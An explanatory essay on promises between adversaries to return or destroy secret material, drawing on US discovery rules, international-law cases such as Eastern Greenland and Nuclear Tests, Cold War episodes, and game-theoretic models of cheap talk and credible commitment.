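# Promises between adversaries to return or destroy sensitive material

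## What is promised when someone agrees to return or destroy material

A return-or-destroy promise is a commitment by someone who holds another party's secret material to give it back or destroy it. Governments make such promises about classified documents shared between allies. Opponents in a lawsuit make them about the confidential files they exchange before trial, and companies make them when a new employee turns out to have brought a rival's trade secrets. Criminals who have copied a hospital's patient records also make them in exchange for payment. In each case, the party relying on the promise can see very little of what the other side does afterward.

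Throughout, the *owner* is the party whose secret is in the material and who wants the material returned or destroyed. The *holder* has the material and makes the promise. An *undertaking* is any spoken or written statement by the holder about what it will do with the material.

Suppose state A has a 300-page paper file on its coastal radar, giving the stations' locations, their ranges, and the stretches of water that none of them covers. State B, an adversary of A, now has the file. B's foreign minister tells A's ambassador in person, but not in writing, that A will get its file back. In this example, A is the owner and B is the holder.

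Taken literally, the minister has promised only to send a folder from B's capital to A's. The ambassador probably takes the promise to mean much more.

### Four duties

The ambassador's hopes come apart into four duties:

1. B hands over the original.
2. B erases every copy, whether photocopy, scan or backup.
3. B makes no use of what its people learned from the file.
4. B passes nothing on, to another state or to anyone else.

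American civil procedure combines all four duties in one rule. *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* applies when a litigant learns that documents it received from the other side before trial are, or may be, legally privileged. The litigant must promptly "return, sequester, or destroy" the documents and any copies, and must not use or disclose them until the claim of privilege is resolved. It must also take reasonable steps to retrieve any it has already passed on, so the fourth duty covers past disclosures as well as future ones.

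The duties are separate because B can keep any one of them while breaking the other three. Suppose B's courier returns the folder the next morning, complete and in good order. By then, B's clerks have scanned every page, its navy has begun planning patrols through the uncovered water, and a set of scans is on its way to state C. The minister has literally kept his word, but A is hardly better off than before he gave it.

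B could also destroy every copy, wiping the scans and shredding the photocopies, but keep the original in the ministry's safe. Its officers, who have read the original, could then act on it, and one of them could describe the gaps in the radar to a colleague from C. Or B could refrain only from using the material. It would keep the folder and the scans and send a set to C, but forbid its own forces to act on them. (Giving the file to C is arguably a use too, but Rule 26 avoids that question by forbidding use and disclosure separately.) Finally, B could keep and use everything but disclose it to nobody.

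American courts have also treated the first two duties as distinct. In the Ninth Circuit's *J.B. Manning Corp. v. U.S.* (1996), the judges reasoned that it was unreasonable for the government to refuse to return seized originals if copies would serve its investigators well enough. The government could therefore return the documents and still keep copies. An owner who doesn't want the other side to keep copies has to get that into the promise, as lawyers who draft agreements do. JD Supra's *Whose Data Is It Anyway?* reproduces a Missouri federal court's form order, which requires the return of confidential documents, including copies, within a set number of days after the case ends. Keeping a copy can even be a wrong in itself. In *Richman v. United States*, a court found an ongoing unreasonable seizure where the government had kept a complete copy of a man's computer files, along with related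 online material, for years after the investigation had ended.

The duty not to use the material is the hardest of the four to define because it applies to what people know, not to an object. B's officers can't make themselves forget what they read in the file. They may also have used it to make notes, a chart of the gaps, or perhaps a boat designed to slip through them. These are *derivatives*, things made from the material that still exist after it is destroyed.

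Sometimes a derivative reveals that its holder used the original material. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* collects American cases in which the alleged use was visible from outside, including one about a software product that had the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's code. According to the article, an owner who suspects that a stolen file has shaped an AI model has much less hope of showing it, because even the people who build such models can't fully explain how they work.

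### Why a file is not like a ship

States have long practice in returning prisoners and ships, but returning files is different. If B releases A's captured sailor, B no longer holds him, and if B gives back A's patrol boat, B can no longer sail it. In both cases, the handover fulfils B's promise and proves that B has fulfilled it.

This works because the thing is what lawyers and economists call *rivalrous*. The Law Commission's *Digital Assets* (2025), a review of the law of England and Wales, defines a thing as rivalrous if one person's use of it necessarily prejudices its use by others. The commission uses this property to distinguish crypto-tokens from ordinary digital files, which lack it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports the commission's view that information in itself is "neither rivalrous nor independent", where an independent thing is one that exists apart from any legal claims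 to it.

The paper in A's folder is rivalrous, like the boat, but the words on it, which A wants to protect, are not. Returning the folder settles which government has the paper. It doesn't settle whether B still has the words, because copying leaves the original intact. A copy that B keeps after claiming to have returned or destroyed the file is a *retained copy*, and the returned folder may show no sign that one exists.

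Even after returning a ship, B can keep information about it, because B's engineers can measure it first. A then recovers the hull but not the secrecy of its design. B still loses the use of the ship, though, while someone who returns a file may lose almost nothing.

One recent treaty has a rule that fits this difference. Britain and Portugal signed it in September 2025, and it was not yet in force when the British government published it that December. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Information* (2025) lets the state that supplied information ask for its return only if the information is in non-electronic form. Otherwise the receiving state destroys the information when that state no longer needs it. The text gives no reason, but a plausible one is that "returning" an electronic file just means sending the owner another copy.

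### Return, destruction and sealing

B can settle the matter with A by returning the file, destroying it, or *sealing* it. A sealed file is kept intact but closed and unused, under the control of the holder or a third party. Rule 26 treats the three options as interchangeable, using "sequester" for sealing, but they leave A and B in rather different positions.

When B returns the folder, A also gains evidence. A's security officers can see which sections B had, which pages are missing, and whether someone has taken out the staples to feed the sheets through a scanner. They can then move only the radar stations that those pages describe. B also loses the means to prove that the file is genuine. If B later publishes scans, A can call them forgeries, which is harder to do while B has the original with its stamps and signatures. In exchange, B publicly shows good faith and ends the complaint,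 and it may give up very little if it has kept a scan.

Destruction spares both sides the handover. A need not worry that the folder will get lost on the way back, or that a thief or a later government will find it in B's archive. But A loses evidence of which pages B had and whether anyone had opened them, and without knowing what B saw, A can't tell what to change. B benefits from the loss of evidence. It needn't reveal how much it took or what its analysts wrote in the margins, and if it took the file unlawfully, the best evidence against it is gone. A therefore has good reason to ask for an inventory, or for a look at the material, before accepting destruction.

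The loss matters less to an owner who already knows what the holder has. Rule 26 requires the party that produced the documents to preserve them until the dispute over them ends, so the evidence survives if the recipient shreds its copies. In *Carpenter v. Allen*, a trial court ordered the American government to destroy seized records instead of returning them, partly because the people who wanted them back already had copies, but the government appealed.

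Sealing postpones the choice. The folder goes into a closed container in B's ministry or, better for A, in the keeping of a neutral state. A may still get the file back with its evidence intact, and a broken seal would show that someone had opened the container. B has conceded nothing about who is entitled to the file and still has something to bargain with. This suits a dispute that a third party will decide, and Rule 26 accordingly lets the recipient present the disputed information to the court under seal. But the file still exists. If B holds the container, it can open it whenever the promise no longer suits it, and resealing it would not undo what B's officers had read. Sealing also does nothing about scans B made beforehand.

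### How the holder came to have the material

The minister's sentence would sound the same however B got the file, but A should hear it differently in each case.

B may have *seized* the file openly and under a claim of authority, for example when its customs officers opened a bag at the airport or its navy boarded a ship. A knows that the file is gone and roughly what was in it. B thinks it was entitled to take the file and may regard returning it as a favour.

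B may have *stolen* the material. A thief claims no right to it and usually gives no notice, and the original often never moves. Article 4 of the European Union's trade secrets directive, as reproduced by EU Monitor, lists unauthorised copying of documents or electronic files as a form of unlawful acquisition, along with unauthorised access and appropriation. If B's agents photographed the file and left it in its drawer, A still has the original. The first duty then doesn't apply, and the promise covers only copies. A may also not know how much B has, and B can't promise to destroy the photographs without admitting that it took them.

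A may have *lent* the file for some joint purpose when relations were better. In that case, the owner consented and the duties were written down before the dispute. Under the treaty that the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published, for example, the receiving state may use the information only for the purpose for which the other state supplied it, unless the supplier agrees otherwise in writing. It may make only as many copies as an official purpose requires, and it must destroy the material to the same standards as its own secrets.

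The Government of Canada's *Agreement on the Security of Information* (2026) with Japan, in force since January 2026, likewise forbids other uses and any release to third parties without written approval. It also requires the receiving state to have procedures for identifying, locating and inventorying what it has received, and each side must keep a register of the people it has authorised to see classified material. This record-keeping matters because even an honest holder can't erase all its copies if it has lost track of them.

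Lastly, B may have *produced* the material itself. Suppose A and B sign a treaty that bans a type of missile and obliges B to destroy its own drawings. The secret is B's, so A is the owner only in the extended sense that it wants the material gone. B has nothing to give back, so it can only destroy or seal the drawings. A may never have seen them and starts from B's declaration of how many there are. The engineers who drew them will remember a good deal.

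### Belief and evidence

Whichever way B got the file, A has to decide whether to believe the minister. A *credible promise* is one that A can see B will have reason to keep when the time comes. Sincerity when the promise is made isn't enough, because A can't observe it and B's interests may have changed by next month. In *Cheap Talk*, the economists Farrell and Rabin (1996) use a related term, "self-committing", for a statement of intent that the speaker has an incentive to carry out if the listener believes it.

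*Cheap talk* is a statement that someone can make, and later break, without any direct penalty. It needn't be false, and Farrell and Rabin argue that it can convey information where the two sides' interests overlap. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, describes a case in which it conveys none because the speaker wants the same response from the listener whatever the truth is. B is close to that position, because it would like A to believe that the scans are gone whether or not they are.

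*Verification* means gathering evidence, independent of B's word, that B has kept the promise. A certificate of destruction stamped by B doesn't count, because it only repeats B's word. If A's ambassador watches the folder burn, that verifies what happened to the folder, but not to any copies.

*Model weights* are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Weights are stored as files, so B could return them and keep a copy, as it could with scanned pages. B could also benefit from the weights without anyone there reading them.

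## What a spoken promise binds a state to

In a private conversation, B's foreign minister promised that B would return the file, but he signed nothing. His promise may still bind B, because under international law a state can take on an obligation by speech alone.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main treaty about treaties, applies only to written agreements between states, but under Article 3 that limit doesn't affect the legal force of agreements "not in written form". Customary law therefore governs spoken agreements, and the leading case began with two conversations in Norway in 1919.

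### The Ihlen declaration

On 14 July 1919, Denmark's envoy in Christiania, now Oslo, called on Nils Claus Ihlen, the Norwegian foreign minister. The Paris Peace Conference was about to consider Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago that Norway wanted, and the envoy told Ihlen that Denmark wouldn't oppose this. He added that Denmark was seeking recognition of its sovereignty over all of Greenland and trusted that Norway would make no difficulties about it. Eight days later, Ihlen told him that Norway "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question", and recorded his reply in a one-sentence minute.

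In 1921 Denmark asked for the promise in writing. Norway refused, objecting that Denmark meant to extend a trade monopoly to all of Greenland, which would shut out Norwegian hunters and fishermen. In July 1931 Norway proclaimed its occupation of part of the east coast, and Denmark sued.

In *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland* (1933), the Permanent Court of International Justice considered it "beyond all dispute" that Norway was bound by the reply of its foreign minister, Ihlen, because he had given it on behalf of his government, at the request of another state's diplomat, on a matter within his province. The Court didn't treat the reply as recognition of Danish sovereignty, because Ihlen had used the future tense and both sides had expected a later settlement. But the reply did oblige Norway not to contest that sovereignty, and so not to occupy any part of Greenland. Norway argued that Ihlen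 would have refused if Denmark had mentioned its trade monopoly, but the Court answered that Norway could have foreseen this. It held by twelve votes to two that the occupation was unlawful and invalid, relying also on other grounds, including older treaties.

Ihlen's sentence has almost no content of its own, so the judges worked out what "this question" meant from the Danish request that came before it. If A's ambassador spells out all four duties and the minister replies that there will be no difficulty, the minister has arguably accepted all four. A request for only the file may leave the minister's state bound to return the folder and nothing more.

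Denmark was also lucky in its evidence, because Norway itself produced Ihlen's minute and Denmark accepted the wording. Anzilotti, one of the two dissenting judges, thought the Court should have begun by asking whether the two governments had made a valid agreement. He concluded that they had, by purely verbal declarations, and added that no question of proof arose, since both sides agreed on what Ihlen had told the envoy. B's minister, by contrast, might deny the conversation.

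### The intention to be bound

Four decades later, judges in The Hague found a binding promise in public statements rather than in a reply to a request made in a private meeting. Australia and New Zealand had sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. France refused to take part in the case, but its officials kept discussing the tests publicly. In June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. In July the president told a press conference that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In October the defence minister stated twice that there would be none in 1975.

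Australia's attorney-general told the Australian Senate that France had given nothing that protected Australia legally. The International Court of Justice (1974), the successor to the Permanent Court, disagreed. It held that a state must keep an undertaking it makes publicly and with an intent to be bound, even if it receives nothing in return and no other state accepts the offer. The court added that whether the statement is oral or written "makes no essential difference".

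To determine France's intention, the judges looked at what its officials had said and at the circumstances. They also noted that France had dropped a qualification. A French note to New Zealand in June had described the coming tests as the last "in the normal course of events". In October the defence minister left those words out, and he agreed that he had when someone pointed it out. The Court treated the statements together as a single commitment by the French state, which France could not reconsider at will.

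This result was convenient for the judges, because Australia now had what it wanted and they could end the case without deciding whether the tests were lawful. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the decision, suggests that a ruling that they were unlawful might well have been ignored. It does seem odd that the judges found such a firm promise in words that its main beneficiary thought worthless.

The judges also said that a statement limiting a state's freedom of action should be interpreted narrowly. This can limit what a promise covers, as New Zealand found in 1995 when it asked the Court to reopen the case after France announced a new series of underground tests. The Court refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere.

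The International Law Commission (2006), the United Nations body that develops and codifies international law, adopted ten Guiding Principles on unilateral declarations. B's minister easily meets some of their requirements. A foreign minister's office gives him the authority to commit his state, and he may do so orally.

Publicity is more of a problem, because the first principle covers declarations "publicly made" and the minister spoke to one ambassador in a closed room. Ihlen also spoke in private, but the Commission doesn't regard his case as a counter-example, since it concerned only relations between Denmark and Norway. The Commission also notes a dispute over whether Ihlen's declaration was unilateral. If it was half of an agreement, as Anzilotti thought, the lack of an audience matters less.

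Under the seventh principle, a declaration creates obligations only if it is clear and specific, and any doubt about their scope counts in favour of the state that made it. This should worry A, because on that reading the minister's sentence covers the folder and little else.

A has somewhat better protection if B changes its mind. Under the tenth principle, a state can't revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily, and one factor in judging whether a revocation is arbitrary is how far the other side has relied on the declaration. If A left its radar stations where they were because it believed the minister, B would find it harder to justify withdrawing the promise. A court may also presume that B will comply in good faith, as the International Court did in 2014 with Australia's undertaking about documents seized from a lawyer for Timor-Leste. But A would need B's consent to bring the case to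 court.

### Why governments choose speech

In *Agreement design* terms, the choice of a spoken promise looks strange.

Guzman, who studies how states design their agreements, points out that international law offers few ways to enforce a commitment, yet states often choose forms that make their commitments even less credible.

The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) that a treaty makes a promise more credible by staking the state's reputation on it. A government that breaks a treaty becomes a less attractive partner, may face retaliation, and can come to look like an enemy that makes promises to deceive. Informal agreements put less at stake, which is often why governments choose them. The more specific reasons Lipson gives are speed, secrecy, freedom from ratification, and ease of revision or exit, each of which also weakens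 the promise.

A minister can make a spoken promise in a minute, while a treaty can take years, some of which negotiators use to settle details. According to the abridged version of Lipson's article reprinted in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg 2007), the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 took eight years to complete. The SALT II agreement on strategic arms took seven, and the US Senate still did not ratify it. Lipson observes that spoken agreements rarely spell out contingencies or remedies. His example is the cooperation between American and Israeli intelligence agencies, which exchange information and also spy on each other. Some of this spying is normal and some is a betrayal, and it can be hard to tell which is which. B's archivist might likewise think that keeping one photocopy for the record is normal.

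Secrecy lets both governments avoid a public argument about what they have conceded. But if only A knows about the minister's promise, only A will think worse of B for breaking it. To warn anyone else, A would have to admit that it had lost its radar file.

A leader who avoids ratification doesn't have to persuade a legislature, but the legislature hasn't committed itself to the promise. After the Senate failed to ratify SALT II, the State Department announced in March 1981 that the United States "would not undercut" the agreement if the Soviet Union did the same. Reagan administration officials kept arguing about this position for another year before the president publicly adopted it. B's next government could regard the promise as only a statement by a former minister.

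Members of OPEC, the oil producers' organisation, keep their quota agreements informal so that they can adjust them as the market changes. That flexibility doesn't suit A, which needs B's promise to last as long as the gaps in A's radar remain. If B can quietly abandon the promise after a year, it can use the file then.

A treaty wouldn't necessarily protect A either. Lipson argues that reputation matters least when the immediate stakes are highest, such as when war is near, because leaders then care less about future agreements. That is also when B's navy would most want the file. He also notes that a state already known for breaking promises risks little by making another promise.

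### The Jupiter missiles

The best-known spoken promise of the Cold War ended well. In October 1962, while the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, the United States had fifteen Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey. On the night of 27 October, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, invited the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to see him. Dobrynin reported to Moscow that they "talked alone" (*Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, 1962).

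According to the cable, as quoted by the website Awesome Stories, Kennedy told Dobrynin that the president was ready to come to an agreement on Turkey but would need "4 - 5 months" to withdraw the bases because of NATO's procedures. Kennedy's own memorandum to Secretary of State Dean Rusk is more guarded. In it, he reports telling Dobrynin that there could be no quid pro quo, but that he was sure the matter could be resolved satisfactorily after four or five months. Someone who read only the memorandum might not call this a deal. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls it a "hedged promise".

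The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to get the deal in writing. On 29 October, Dobrynin delivered a confidential letter from him to the president that recorded the understanding about Turkey, but Robert Kennedy handed it back the next day. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, reported that Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" and the timetable, but "without any mention that this is connected to the Cuban events". Kennedy wouldn't exchange even secret letters about it because, he said, such a letter might surface one day and harm his political career.

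Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey was legally weaker than Ihlen's. An attorney general has no automatic authority to commit his country abroad, although Kennedy was plainly speaking for the president. Because he refused to leave a written record, a court would also have found it hard to establish an intention to be bound. Yet the Americans kept their promise, whereas Norway had occupied part of Greenland even though Ihlen's promise was binding. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, about a month later than Kennedy's longer estimate.

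The Jupiters were easy to give up. They stood above ground, took a long time to fuel and were vulnerable to a first strike. American submarines carrying Polaris missiles could take over their role. Breaking the promise could have reopened a crisis that had nearly led to nuclear war, and Khrushchev would have known, because his government could find out whether the missiles were still at their launch sites.

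This last point makes the episode weak evidence for promises to delete. A withdrawn missile is like the returned patrol boat, and by the summer of 1963 Moscow didn't need to rely on Kennedy's word that the Jupiters were gone. A can't check in the same way whether B has kept copies. Scans could also become more useful to B with time, whereas the Jupiters were already becoming obsolete. The Jupiter case does show that a government can keep an unwritten promise when doing so requires little sacrifice and the other side can check.

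### What Gorbachev heard in 1990

On 9 February 1990, as the two German states moved towards unification, US Secretary of State James Baker met Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow. Baker asked whether Gorbachev would prefer a united Germany outside NATO, or one inside it with assurances that NATO's jurisdiction would not move one inch to the east. Gorbachev replied that any extension of NATO's zone was unacceptable, and Baker agreed.

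The two men never put this exchange into a written agreement. The treaty on Germany signed that September restricted foreign forces in the former East Germany but contained no promise about the countries beyond it. NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999, and Russian leaders have accused the West of breaking its word.

The historian Mark Kramer rejected the accusation in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009). On his reading of the declassified records, Baker and Gorbachev were discussing East Germany, and neither side raised NATO membership for other Eastern European countries. The political scientist Joshua Shifrinson disagreed in *Deal or No Deal?* (2016), arguing that American officials had repeatedly given informal assurances against NATO's expansion, and that these can't be dismissed for being unsigned, since states regularly rely on informal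 understandings.

Kramer has the better legal case. Baker was putting an option to Gorbachev in the middle of a negotiation, which falls short of a clear and specific undertaking, and the later treaty dealt with the same subject in narrower terms. Shifrinson is more persuasive about what Gorbachev could reasonably have expected when the meeting ended. But the two scholars disagree far less about what was said than about how much territory it covered. Good notes wouldn't have settled that, and A's ambassador could face the same dispute over what the word "file" covers.

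### What writing adds

A signed text would help with that problem. Lipson gives the standard reasons why domestic law often requires written contracts: writing makes people more cautious before they commit, shows them that they have taken on specific obligations, and leaves better evidence if they later disagree. A would benefit mainly from fixed content, because the text could list all four duties and define what counts as a copy. A could also show the document to a court or an ally. The signature would identify the official who made the promise and make it harder for B to dismiss him as a junior diplomat speaking without authority.

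Signing a document would do little to change B's reasons for keeping or breaking the promise. The scans would be just as useful to its navy afterwards, and if A had no way of finding them, B could sign and still keep them all.

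## When a promise without a court is credible

B's minister has promised, perhaps in writing, but A can't take him to court unless B agrees. A has to judge whether B would keep the promise for its own reasons.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, describes how people in such a position make themselves believed. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to think he won't pay more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little. But the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so his claim has become true and the seller can see that it has. Schelling calls this a commitment.

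A promise needs some way to bind the person who makes it. Schelling points out that a company can borrow because it has the "right" to be sued, even though that right sounds like a burden. He contrasts this with a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will identify him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but he can't bind himself to it. One way out is for the prisoner to confess to a crime of his own, so that the kidnapper could expose him in turn. B is in much the same position as the prisoner, because it has knowledge that it can't hand back.

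Both sides lose if they can't solve this problem. Suppose a retained copy is worth 10 to B, and its destruction is worth 30 to A. If A paid B 20 and B destroyed the copy, each side would be better off by 10. But once B has the money, it does better by keeping the copy, so A, expecting this, doesn't pay. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argues that such commitment problems are one of two basic reasons why rational states fight when a bargain would suit both better. The other is private information that states have reasons to misrepresent. A faces both difficulties, since it doesn't know what B copied and couldn't hold B to a bargain even if it did.

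### What talk can convey

Farrell and Rabin add a second test to the one for self-committing statements. A statement is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If Susan wants to eat with Roberto and tells him which restaurant she is going to, her statement passes both tests. She has no reason to mislead him, and once he believes her she has a reason to go there.

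The promise "We will destroy the scans" fails both. B wants A to believe it whether or not B intends to keep it. Worse, A's belief gives B a reason to break the promise. If A trusts B, it leaves its radar stations where they are and the scans stay useful, whereas moving the stations would make the scans out of date.

Farrell and Rabin give an example in which two partners each choose how hard to work. Both get 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack, but if only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Slacking gives the higher payoff whatever the other does, so a promise to work hard shouldn't change anything. They concede that real people cooperate more in such games, and lie less, than theory predicts. But the minister is promising on behalf of the navy, the archive and the next government as well as himself, so this might reassure A less than it would if he were going to erase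 the scans himself.

The prospects are better if A and B each hold a file of the other's and would rather destroy it, provided the other does the same. In another of Farrell and Rabin's games, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits, while one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who is believed does best by hunting stag. It isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also gains if the other hunts stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann thought that this made the statement unbelievable, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that saying it would help a good deal.

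Talk can also help A find out how much B copied, if their interests partly coincide. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who wants to shade the truth. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. (The original proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired without changing the theorem.)

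Suppose B fears that state C has obtained the same pages, and so wants A to protect roughly the right stretch of coast. But B is embarrassed, and would like A to think it copied ten percentage points less of the file than it did. An exact figure from B would be useless, because A would correct for the understatement and B would then lower the figure further. Suppose also that A thinks every share from none to all is equally likely, and that each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between A's estimate and the estimate that side prefers. B can then credibly say whether it copied more or less than 70 per cent. If it copied exactly 70 per cent, it would like A to estimate 60. A would estimate 35 if B said "less" and 85 if B said "more". Both are 25 points from 60, so B would be indifferent between the two answers. At any other share, B prefers the true answer. If B wanted to understate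 by 25 points or more, nothing it said would inform A.

So A may learn something by asking how much B took, even though it can't learn much by asking whether the scans are gone.

### A condition for keeping the promise

An illustrative model with invented numbers combines B's reasons. Suppose B decides once, on the day of the promise, whether to keep a copy. The copy is worth G to B, and A discovers it with probability q. If A discovers it, B incurs a penalty L and loses its dealings with A, which would otherwise be worth V to B in every later period. B values a gain next period at δ times the same gain now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

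Continued dealings are then worth δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1−δ). If B destroys the copy, it gets the whole of that sum. If it keeps the copy, it gains G but has a chance q of paying L and losing the sum. B therefore has reason to keep its promise when

G ≤ q[L + δV/(1−δ)]

Let G = 10, L = 20, V = 5 and δ = 0.9. Future dealings are then worth 45, so B loses 65 if discovered and keeps the promise only if q is at least 10/65, or about 0.15. If q is 0.05, B's expected loss from cheating is 3.25. To raise that loss to 10, either the penalty L would have to rise from 20 to 155 or V would have to rise from 5 to 20.

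| Change to the example | Lowest q at which B keeps its promise |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| The copy is worth twice as much (G = 20) | 0.31 |
| B cares less about the future (δ = 0.5) | 0.40 |
| A discovers copies only after ten periods | 0.44 |
| B expects no further dealings (V = 0) | 0.50 |
| B stakes a further 50 on its promise (L = 70) | 0.09 |

The model assumes that B weighs gains against expected losses, that B can destroy every copy, and that A punishes every breach it finds. It also assumes that A finds a retained copy at once or never, except in the row about delay. Finally, it assumes that both governments share an understanding of the stakes, which critics of Schelling's approach would dispute. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War led Schelling to misrepresent the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam.

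The condition also assumes that A never blames B wrongly. Suppose instead that A punishes an honest B with probability f, perhaps because a clerk in A's own ministry leaked the same pages. B now risks punishment even if it behaves, so cheating raises that risk by only q − f, which replaces q in the condition. With q = 0.2 and f = 0.1, cheating adds only 6.5 to B's expected loss, and B keeps the copy.

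Even when the condition holds, A may not be able to tell, because it has to estimate what the copy is worth to B, and B has a strong incentive to understate that value. B's decision also depends on its own estimate of q. An agent in B's archive deters B only if B suspects he is there, and A can hardly tell B about him without losing him as a source.

### Missiles and memory cards

The value of q depends largely on what B promised to give up. A state can check on missiles, as Moscow could with the Jupiters, and it can look more than once. If each look has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a hidden missile, and the looks are independent, ten looks have about a 97 per cent chance of revealing it.

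B could keep scans of the radar file on a memory card in someone's desk, where even repeated searches of B's archive won't find them. B's navy can also use the scans without revealing that it has them. If its boats sail through the water the radar doesn't cover only now and then, A may think it's luck.

According to Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition), enforcing a promise requires both an authority able to punish and a way to tell when punishment is due. Schelling thought postwar disarmament talks had trouble with both, and noted that even guaranteed punishment can't enforce a promise if nobody can detect a breach. In the condition, q multiplies everything B stands to lose, so a government that threatens to ruin B but has no chance of finding the copy adds nothing to B's expected loss.

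Inspections and other means of detection can raise q. Where compliance is hard to see, Schelling suggests basing the bargain on something visible. For example, a politician who buys votes in a secret ballot can agree to pay only if he wins. A could likewise impose the penalty whenever B's patrols enter the uncovered water or a page of the file turns up in another country. This would catch more breaches, but it would also punish an honest B for coincidences and other people's leaks, so it would raise f as well as q.

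### Making the copy worth less

Schelling remarks that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. A can similarly make the scans less useful by moving its radar stations. If it moves enough of them to reduce G from 10 to 3, B has reason to keep its promise even at q = 0.05, because its expected loss from breaking it is 3.25, which is more than G. The promise becomes credible only after A has stopped relying on it for most of the coast, but it may still protect the stations that A couldn't afford to move.

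This isn't possible for some secrets, because A can't move the seabed or give an exposed agent a different past. A copy with little value today may be worth much more in a crisis, so A shouldn't judge G only by what B could do with the file now.

Sometimes G is low without any effort by the owner. Schelling mentions companies that give their trade secrets to a statistical bureau, which is committed to destroying the individual figures after it computes the totals. The bureau depends on companies' continued trust and has no factory in which to use their methods, whereas B has a navy that could use the material.

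### Hostages and continued dealings

B can also add to what it stands to lose by giving a *hostage*, something of value that B forfeits if the owner finds that it broke the promise. Kings once sent their children to each other's courts as hostages. Schelling proposed, only half seriously, that every American five-year-old attend kindergarten in Russia to assure the Russians that America wouldn't attack. But he noted that a king who sends his daughter can't prove that he loves her, so the other court may not know how much she is worth to him.

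The economist Oliver Williamson raised another difficulty in *Credible Commitments* (1983), which is that the party receiving a hostage may want to keep it. He reasoned that a king who cherishes two daughters equally should send the less attractive one, since the other court will be less tempted to find a pretext for keeping her. B runs the same risk if it deposits money with A. B could use a bank in a neutral state instead, but someone would still have to decide whether B had cheated.

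A might instead keep one of B's secrets and threaten to publish it if B publishes the radar file. This gives B a good reason not to publish, because A would notice, but it does much less to stop B from quietly keeping the scans for its own navy. B would also have to trust A with a secret, so each government would be both owner and holder.

In the example, continued dealings with A account for 45 of the 65 that B would lose. Schelling thought trust often rests on this kind of calculation, with each side seeing that future agreements are worth more than what it could gain by cheating now. If the two sides won't be dealing with each other for long, he suggested dividing one bargain into many small ones. For example, if two people have each agreed to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does, they can take turns making small payments, so neither ever risks more than one instalment.

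Returning a file in stages works badly because the file can be copied first. B could return the 300 pages in thirty batches, and A could reward it after each one, but B might have scanned all 300 before sending the first batch. A would learn only whether B hands over paper when it says it will, and B could do that every time and still use the scans as it planned.

Other small agreements could be more useful. If B returns stranded fishermen promptly and keeps to a deal on harbour fees, A learns that B values the relationship. But a government planning one large betrayal also has a reason to keep small promises first. V can also vanish quickly, as it would if B's leaders came to expect a war with A.

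### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two costly ways for a leader to convince another state. A leader *ties hands* by arranging to suffer later if he doesn't follow through, for example because voters would punish him. He *sinks costs* by paying up front for something, such as moving troops, whether or not he follows through. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused.

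In the model, tying hands adds to L. A sunk cost doesn't appear in the condition, because B has already incurred it by the time B decides whether to keep the copy, but it can help A work out what kind of government B is.

Suppose q is 0.2 and A doesn't know whether B wants to go on dealing with it. If B does, with V = 5, it will keep its promise, because it would gain 10 by cheating but lose an expected 13. If V is 0, B will cheat. Suppose also that if A doesn't believe B, it will move its stations and end all dealings, leaving B with nothing either way. Being believed is then worth 45 to a B that wants the relationship but only 6 to a cheat, who gains 10 from the scans and faces an expected penalty of 4. If B first pays A 10 in compensation and expects only A's belief in return, A can infer that B isn't a cheat, because a cheat would pay more than it gained.

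In practice, a single act can both cost a government money and change what it will want to do later. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising an army does both, because it costs money whatever happens and improves the chance of winning a war. In his model, a government may sometimes bluff, unlike in models that treat the two effects separately. Even an expensive gesture is therefore imperfect evidence that B intends to keep its promise.

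Tying hands by making a public promise is harder. Schelling points out that even if everyone hears the promise, a government can't stake its reputation on it when the outcome is "inherently not observable". B's president could announce on television that B has erased every scan, but his audience couldn't tell whether that was true. Many of his voters might also be pleased to learn that he had fooled an adversary.

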